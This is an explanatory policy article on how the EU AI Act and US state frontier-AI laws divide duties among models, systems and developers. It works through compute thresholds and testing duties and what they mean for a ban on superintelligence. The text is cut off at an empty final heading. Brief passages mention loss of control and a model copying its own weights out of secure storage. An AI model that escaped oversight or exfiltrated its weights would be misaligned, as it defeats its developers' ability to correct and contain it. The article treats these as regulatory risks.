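# Models, systems and developers: what the EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws regulate, and what that means for a ban on superintelligence

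## What is the difference between regulating a model, a system and a developer?

The European Union and a few American states have passed laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on companies that develop very large models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done much the same, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois now has a statute too, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

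The EU, California and New York laws impose duties on companies that build advanced AI, but let them build it no matter how capable it is. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit companies from building AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its drafters have to decide whether the ban applies to a trained model, the product or agent built around the model, or the company that develops both.

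### From trained weights to a team of agents

Suppose a company trains a language model with 200 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The company runs trillions of words of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a file of about 400 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. The file does nothing until some code feeds it an input and does the arithmetic.

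The file and that code together are the AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same definition, in which a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture that specifies exactly how the parameters turn an input into an output.

When the company puts the model behind a chat page, it has an AI system. Sun and colleagues define the model as the components of that system that consist of trained parameters. These include the weights and any small trained adapter that adjusts them. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, is only text, so it isn't part of the model. Neither is the database from which the product fetches documents, nor the setting that controls how random the replies are. Output filters are harder to classify because a list of banned words is ordinary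 software, while a trained filter has parameters of its own.

There is no settled usage of "AI model" and "AI system". Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model". A 2024 memorandum from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted, describes a model in five different ways. Companies also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product around the model.

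The difference can affect whether a remedy fixes the problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, the product, because of how OpenAI had collected the personal data it used to train GPT-3.5, the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added some disclosures. But whatever the model had learned from the data may well have stayed in its weights, as Sun and colleagues point out, and a remedy aimed at the product could not remove it.

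Now the company uses the same file to build a team of agents. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. To make one, engineers write scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools (such as a browser or a place to run code), stores notes on earlier steps and calls the model repeatedly until the job is done. With more scaffolding, one copy of the model can split a job into pieces and pass them to a hundred other copies. This system can do far more than the chat page could, even though the model's weights are the same.

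In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the abilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models inside. This is the main technical reason to doubt that a law should look only at models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one big model merely because each took less computation to train.

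They also describe a company with two models: a very capable agent that lacks any dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weak model that has that knowledge. Tests on either model alone could be reassuring, but the danger would appear when the company connected them.

### The four parts of a law on advanced AI

Whether a statute's title refers to models, systems or developers, its requirements apply to people and companies, because a court cannot fine a model. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court found that components around the model had led it to produce the obscene replies, and that the app's developers were at fault. The distinction between model and system helped the court decide whom to blame.

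So "model law" and "developer law" are loose labels. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat SB 1047 as the leading American example of model-based regulation, because whether it applied would have depended on a fact about the model, the amount of computation used to train it. But the bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

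It is easier to compare these laws after splitting each one into four parts.

| Part | Meaning | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact that brings someone under the law | Training compute, revenue, research spending, a capability |
| Duty-holder | The person or company that must obey and can face punishment | The developer of a model, the supplier of a product, a business that uses it |
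| Regulated object | The thing whose risk the duty-holder must assess, limit or prevent | A model, a system, an activity, a company's practices |
| Moment | The point at which the duty begins | Before training, internal use, release, modification, an incident |

What triggers a law and what the law requires can vary independently. A law could be triggered by a company's size and require tests of every model the company makes. Another could be triggered by a single large model and require better locks and staff vetting across the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly propose moving the trigger from the model to the company, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

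Some disagreements that seem to be about how much to regulate are partly about what to regulate. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that calls for comprehensive regulation conflate the application of AI systems within a country with the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. He thinks governments can and already do regulate application, but that the usual tools work much less well for development. A ban on superintelligence falls under development, the harder category, at least if it applies before anyone has used the system.

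The law also needs to define carefully who holds the duties, because a company can split itself into several legal entities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper on how to count the resources used to develop a model, defines the "developer" as the whole entity that creates the model, even if it consists of several legal entities in formal partnership. The paper's definition of "development" is similarly broad and includes writing scaffolding. Under a narrower definition, one subsidiary could train the weights, a sister company could build the agents, and each could say the other did the risky part.

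Product law usually applies when a product is released. That works for a chat page with paying customers, but it works badly for the team of agents if the company keeps them for its own use, because they can act on the outside world without anyone having bought them. Rules can also apply after an incident. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the theft of a model's weights among them.

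### Training compute

Training compute, the trigger that appears in all of these laws, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because capability tends to rise with it. But it measures risk only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal think tank LawAI, describes compute as a stand-in for capability, which is in turn a stand-in for risk.

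The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) popularised this estimate. It leaves out operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once, but these are a small share of the total for large models reading passages of moderate length.

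The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active parameters.

Two dense models will serve as examples from here on. The 200-billion-parameter model from above, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to

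6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A larger model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The EU's threshold for its heaviest model duties is 10^25 operations, and the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is 10^26. The 200-billion model is therefore above the European threshold but below the American one, while the trillion model is above both. These are realistic sizes. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26.

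A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method. One of their worked examples assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would need about four days to train the 200-billion model and about four weeks to train the trillion model.

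Estimates of training compute depend heavily on the assumed chip utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own mixture-of-experts models, uses measured utilisation and puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming a flat 30 per cent would have given less than half of that. The choice did not affect whether the model reached 10^25 FLOP, because the total would have been far lower even with every chip running at full speed.

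This would matter for a model close to a threshold. The European Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. For the trillion model, estimated at 1.2 × 10^26, a 30 per cent margin runs from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, so an error that the Commission would tolerate could move the model across the American threshold.

Regulators also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Each choice is defensible, but each gives a developer near the threshold a possible way to stay below it. Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier* compares the problem to the American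 rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

A bigger gap, which better bookkeeping would not close, is that both totals leave out the computation used to run a model. They therefore stay the same when the company turns its chat page into a team of a hundred agents. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, finds that every existing compute-threshold regime is triggered by training compute and that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run models.

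### Why a ban needs a clearer line than a reporting duty

A ban has to tell people beforehand what they may not build, whereas a reporting duty can work even if its threshold is unclear. A company that is unsure whether it has to report a model can file the report anyway and lose little. Under a ban, a company with the same doubt must either drop a project that may have been lawful or go ahead and perhaps commit an offence. LawAI makes the general point that nobody can obey or enforce a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products are in it, and adds that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. A ban based only on capabilities would therefore leave a developer to discover the breach after training the model. A compute limit tells developers in advance what they may not train, but what it prohibits depends on where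 the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists four proposals that would prohibit training above a specified amount of compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Both example models would be illegal under the two lower limits. Under the two proposals at 10^27, a company could lawfully train either model, subject to licensing or monitoring.

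## How does the EU AI Act separate models from systems?

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act covered only AI systems and sorted them by intended use. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) traces this approach partly to the EU's product safety law, which also covers medical devices and toys. Like a toy maker, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what its product is for, so it can work out the risk category before the first sale.

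ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, didn't fit this scheme. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The language model behind it could produce recipes or computer code, and other companies could build it into products that OpenAI had never thought of, so it had no single intended use that would put it in a risk category. Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

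The Act entered into force in August 2024 with both sets of rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026 and kept both sets. The Omnibus delayed some of the system rules, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission more control over systems that come from the same corporate group as their underlying model.

### The legal definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks and can form part of many different systems. A general-purpose AI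 system is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is clearly a general-purpose AI model. It easily passes the European Commission's rough test, which is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company's chat page is a general-purpose AI system. If another firm builds the model into a tool that only ranks job applicants, that tool is also an AI system, but hardly a general-purpose one.

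Recital 97 describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they aren't binding by themselves.) A company therefore supplies a model when it sells other firms access through a programming interface (API), and a system when it opens a chat page to the public, even if both run the same weights on the same servers.

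The Act never defines "AI model". *Zooming in on AI*, a law-firm note on JD Supra, finds this surprising because the Act does define "general-purpose AI model", and that definition begins with the undefined term. Meding considers the distinction between model and system legally unresolved, and does not think Recital 97 settles it. One difficulty is the breadth of the Act's definition of a system. A model running on a server is already machine-based and infers outputs from inputs, so only the recital excludes it from that definition.

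The recital's only example, a user interface, also leaves many cases unclear. Suppose the company sells API access but puts its own standing instructions before every request and runs a filter over every reply. Sun and colleagues would count the instructions as part of a system, but the Act doesn't settle the question. The answer matters because model providers and system providers have different duties. The Omnibus didn't change either definition.

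Agents raise the same difficulty. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will be an AI system, since it usually has some kind of interface, and that the rules for both models and systems apply. It says it can't be more precise because "AI agent" has no legal definition. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that test products, but doesn't define it either. It remains unclear whether a team of a hundred copies of one model is one system or a hundred.

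The rules for systems and the rules for models also begin to apply at different moments. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows three events that can bring an AI system under the rules. A provider can place the system on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, or put it into service, which means supplying it for first use, to a customer or for the provider's own use. A business can also use the system, which makes that business a "deployer". For models, the Act's scope provisions mention only placing on the market, and a model has no deployer under the Act.

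| | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system's intended purpose, or a listed practice | The model's generality, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Duty-holder | Mainly the provider and the deployer | The provider |
| Regulated object | The system in its intended use | The model |
| Moment | Placing on the market, putting into service or use | Mainly placing on the market |

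### What the Act prohibits and requires of systems

The Act sorts systems into levels by how they are used, and it imposes almost no duties for those on the lowest level. The European Commission still cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85 per cent of all systems belong on that level.

The top category covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crime from profiling alone and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet. A company may not place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it for any of these practices. *Chapter II*, an independent guide to this part of the Act, now lists ten prohibitions and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

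Because these bans depend on the practice, the same technology can be legal for one use and illegal for another. An employer may not use an AI system to infer the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out that regulators have to look at the facts of each case. Article 5 does not prohibit any model as such, however large or capable.

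The two prohibitions that the Omnibus added, which took effect on 2 December 2026, come closest to banning a capability. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the law if it supplies a system intended for either purpose. It also breaks the law if it supplies a system whose design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, and it hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent that output. A business that uses a system breaks the law only if it does so to make the prohibited material.

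To apply this test, a regulator may have to examine the model as well as the product around it. The recitals to the Omnibus give examples of suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters and usage restrictions. But the recitals also state that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, video or audio. A company can lawfully build a model that can make the prohibited images, but it may not supply a system that readily makes them and lacks adequate safeguards.

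It is less clear whether the ban covers weights released without an interface. Suppose a company publishes only the weights of an image model that readily produces such pictures. If a model alone isn't a system, as Recital 97 states, then Article 5 doesn't cover the release, because it bans only systems. But the recitals to the Omnibus mention open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. The ban would clearly apply to a firm that added an interface to the model and offered the result to the public.

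A ban on superintelligence could take the same form. It would prohibit companies from selling or using a superintelligent system in the EU, and it could apply to a company that kept the system for itself, since "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. It would not prohibit training the model, because the Act exempts research and development before release. Exempting training is sensible for image generators, since the harm comes when someone makes a picture and the same ability has many lawful uses. It makes much less sense if the main fear is that a superintelligent model could escape control, or someone could steal it, before its developer had sold or used it.

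Adding such a ban would require new legislation, like the Omnibus, which added two prohibitions. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for models on its own, but not the prohibitions in Article 5.

High-risk systems are the next tier below the prohibitions, and companies may sell them if they meet a long list of requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside testing under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the eight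 areas and 2 August 2028 for products.

Most of the Act's substantive duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that an AI agent isn't necessarily high-risk. The classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a team of a hundred agents sold as a general office assistant probably isn't, even if the agents can do far more damage. Making the agents more capable wouldn't change their classification. The Act deals with capability mainly through its rules for models, which impose extra duties on the providers of the most capable ones.

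The transparency rules in Article 50 would still apply to the office assistant. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that others can detect it as artificial. A business that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it.

### One model, three companies

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion model sells API access to a software firm in Spain. The firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer in France buys it. The developer is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider and the employer is the deployer.

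The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give the software firm a separate set of documents, without waiting to be asked. These explain what the model is meant to do and not do, how to integrate it, what inputs and outputs it handles and where its training data came from. (A developer that releases its model under a genuinely free and open-source licence can escape this duty, but only if the model isn't in the systemic-risk class.)

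The software firm needs this information because its own duties are heavier. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the firm will have to show that its tool meets the requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight. But the firm didn't train the model and probably can't inspect the training data. If the tool marks down older applicants, the cause may be in weights that only the developer can retrain.

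To address this dependence, the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

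The employer, as the deployer, receives instructions for use and must take measures to help its staff understand the tool. Under Article 25, a business also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the French employer bought the developer's ordinary chat product instead of the specialist tool and set it up to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

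The developer would then stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to help the employer by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and allowing technical access for testing. But the Act lifts this duty if the developer has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such terms would have all the provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the developer's help.

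These rules assume that a system has a reasonably stable purpose and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make both assumptions less reliable. An agent can choose new tools and take on tasks that nobody listed when it went on sale. The developer, the software firm and the employer may each know only part of what it is doing. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen the existing gaps in what each company knows.

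One company often plays more than one of these roles. For example, the developer's own chat page is a system, and the developer is its provider. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a company that builds its own model into a system and supplies that system has also placed the model on the market. Otherwise, a company that never sold its model separately might argue that it had placed only a system on the market and had no obligations under the model rules. There is a narrow exception for some purely internal processes, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

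The developer therefore has two sets of duties for one chat page. As a model provider, it must document the model, publish the training summary and adopt the copyright policy. As a system provider, it must tell users that they are talking to AI and mark the generated text. It would take on high-risk duties only if it intended the page for one of the listed uses.

### Who enforces the rules

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, enforce most of the rules for systems. In the recruitment example, the AI Office would supervise the developer's model, and national authorities would supervise the Spanish firm's tool and the French employer's use of it.

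The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive power over a system when its provider also developed the general-purpose model inside it. The same applies when the model and the system come from different companies within one "undertaking", the EU term for a single economic unit that may contain several legal entities. If one subsidiary trained the model and a sister company built the agents, the AI Office would supervise both, so a corporate group can't divide supervision by putting its model and agents in separate companies. Each company would still have its own duties as the provider of the model or the system.

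The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. When one company made both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises the system too, except for some types that national authorities supervise. These include systems for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies or banks provide. If the developer of the 200-billion model sold a tool for running power grids, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority the tool.

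The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. The Office can have a system withdrawn or recalled from the market and can fine a company that breaks the rules. A company that refuses to cooperate can face further penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority suspects that a company the Office supervises has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

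Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the split between national authorities and the AI Office could slow action against a dangerous agent. The Omnibus reduces this problem for developers that build agents on their own models, but not for others. If the EU banned superintelligence under Article 5, the AI Office would normally enforce the ban against a developer that made both the model and the agents. If a firm built the superintelligent system by adding scaffolding to another company's model, enforcement would usually fall to a national authority, which has no power to supervise the underlying model.

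## Which models carry the heaviest EU duties, and how far do those duties reach?

The AI Act puts its heaviest model duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models, can harm public health, security or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products built on one model. To see whether its model qualifies, a company checks first whether the model is general-purpose and then whether it is among the most advanced. Each check starts from a training-compute threshold, but the company or the Commission can argue that either result is wrong.

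### The thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25

The Act sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission chose it because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation, and a recital to the Act treats models of at least that size as general-purpose. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a model of that size reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

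The 10^23 figure is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25. The 200-billion-parameter model, at 1.8 × 10^25, exceeds this threshold. A model half that size, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would use 9 × 10^24, just under it.

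High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to rise as models improve. But the Act has no class above systemic risk, so a model that only just matches the most advanced ones would fall under the same articles as a model that greatly outperforms every human.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do through a delegated act, without a new law. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments, still has the 10^25 figure, although the largest training runs had passed ten times that amount by early 2025. The Commission's official page lists only the July 2025 version of its guidelines.

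The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act's criteria for designation, begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The European Commission also mentions tested capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

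If the developer of the 100-billion model runs a hundred copies as a team of agents, the model's training compute stays at 9 × 10^24. The Commission could still designate the model if its tools and scalability gave it capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The extra duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons.

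### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model would report 1.8 × 10^25 operations and explain the calculation. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would have nothing to report yet, but it would have to keep counting, because another 1.5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning would bring its total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

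The EU can therefore learn about a very large model before training starts, at least if the developer plans to release it in the EU. The developer must give notice but doesn't need permission, and it can start training without waiting for a reply.

Along with the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, which can include benchmark scores, forecasts of scores for an unfinished model, and details of its design, training data and the tools it will use. The Commission accepts the argument only if the evidence clearly undermines the presumption. It doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, because in its view a dangerous model with good filters still has risks that the provider must manage.

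The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify it again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

A superintelligence ban that used a compute threshold could similarly let developers contest the result, so that it didn't prohibit large but harmless models. But a developer would have to argue from forecasts of the model's capabilities, and would learn whether they were wrong only after training, as under a ban based on capabilities alone.

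### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, and Springlex's *Article 55* (2024) sets out the additional duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
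|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
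| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't qualify for the exemptions in the open-source column if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence from companies with a very large number of users. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, however open it is.

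Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It also requires providers to assess risks from the model's development, release and use. But it doesn't prohibit any capability or set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

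If the developer of the 200-billion model signs this chapter, it must first write a framework, a general policy on how it assesses risks and which risks it will accept. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then identifies what could go wrong, including four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI as possible causes.

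The company next tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. Under the Code, 20 working days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

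The company sends the AI Office a report on all this by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later, so the Office may not see the complete analysis until after the public has begun using the model.

The company must also keep the weights secure, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. If something goes wrong, it must file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Security breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's secure storage.

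### Does the provider test the weights or the working system?

Suppose the developer tests the 200-billion model by typing questions into a plain text box and finds that it can't carry out a cyberattack. The same weights might still succeed as part of the team of a hundred agents, so a provider that follows the Code also has to test the model with the tools, scaffolding and run-time computation that people are likely to use with it.

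A recital at the start of the chapter says that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems. But it also says that providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the design of the surrounding system, other software and the computing resources available when the model runs. The glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and the risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced version.

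An appendix turns this into a testing requirement. Providers must make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. The listed methods include fine-tuning and changing the prompts, scaffolding, tools and amount of computation the model uses to answer. The tests must at least match what a relevant attacker could achieve and how the provider expects people to use the model. Expected use includes any integration the provider is planning or considering. It also includes ways people already use similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule them out for its own model.

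A developer that plans to sell the team of a hundred agents must therefore test the model with equivalent scaffolding and tools. If it releases only the chat page and adds the agents a year later, it will probably have to update its report, because the Code lists extra tools and more run-time computation among the possible reasons for an update. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The Code is not entirely clear on whether new scaffolding counts as a change to the model, but the glossary's treatment of tools suggests that it does.

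Some developers were already testing this way in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight companies with the appendix. Its examples include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could process or produce, and weapons-related tests that reported results over five attempts. Both give a better idea of what a persistent attacker could do than a single short answer would.

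The requirement still has gaps. A provider can test only the scaffolding it can foresee, and a customer may write better scaffolding. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a capable agent connected to a weak model with dangerous biological knowledge shows another gap. The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, so the agent's developer should consider such combinations, but the weak model's developer would have no such duty if its model was outside the systemic-risk class.

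Companies can choose not to sign the Code, and one that doesn't could argue that simpler tests are enough, because Article 55 requires "model evaluation" and doesn't mention scaffolding. However, the article's reference to risks from a model's use supports the Code's approach. The European Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and access.

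### When a changed model gets a new provider

Developers constantly revise their models, so the European Commission had to decide when a revised model becomes a new one. It counts a model's life cycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle.

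Risk assessment and security duties apply throughout a model's life cycle, so if the developer intends to release the 200-billion model in the EU, it must start managing the risks and protecting the weights during training.

The rule is different when another company makes the change. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion model, the line is

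(1.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A firm with 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 140 days to reach that threshold. For the trillion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the threshold, and says it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

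A firm that doesn't know how much computation went into the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, a firm that modifies a very large model can therefore become a provider after using less computation if it doesn't know the original figure. For the trillion model, the limit is 4 × 10^25 operations if the firm knows the figure and a twelfth of that if it can't find or estimate it.

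A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified version. Its Article 53 documentation only has to cover the modification. The threshold counts only training, so writing elaborate scaffolding around someone else's model doesn't bring a firm closer to it, even if the firm's agents can do far more than the original product.

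### Can the Commission prohibit a model?

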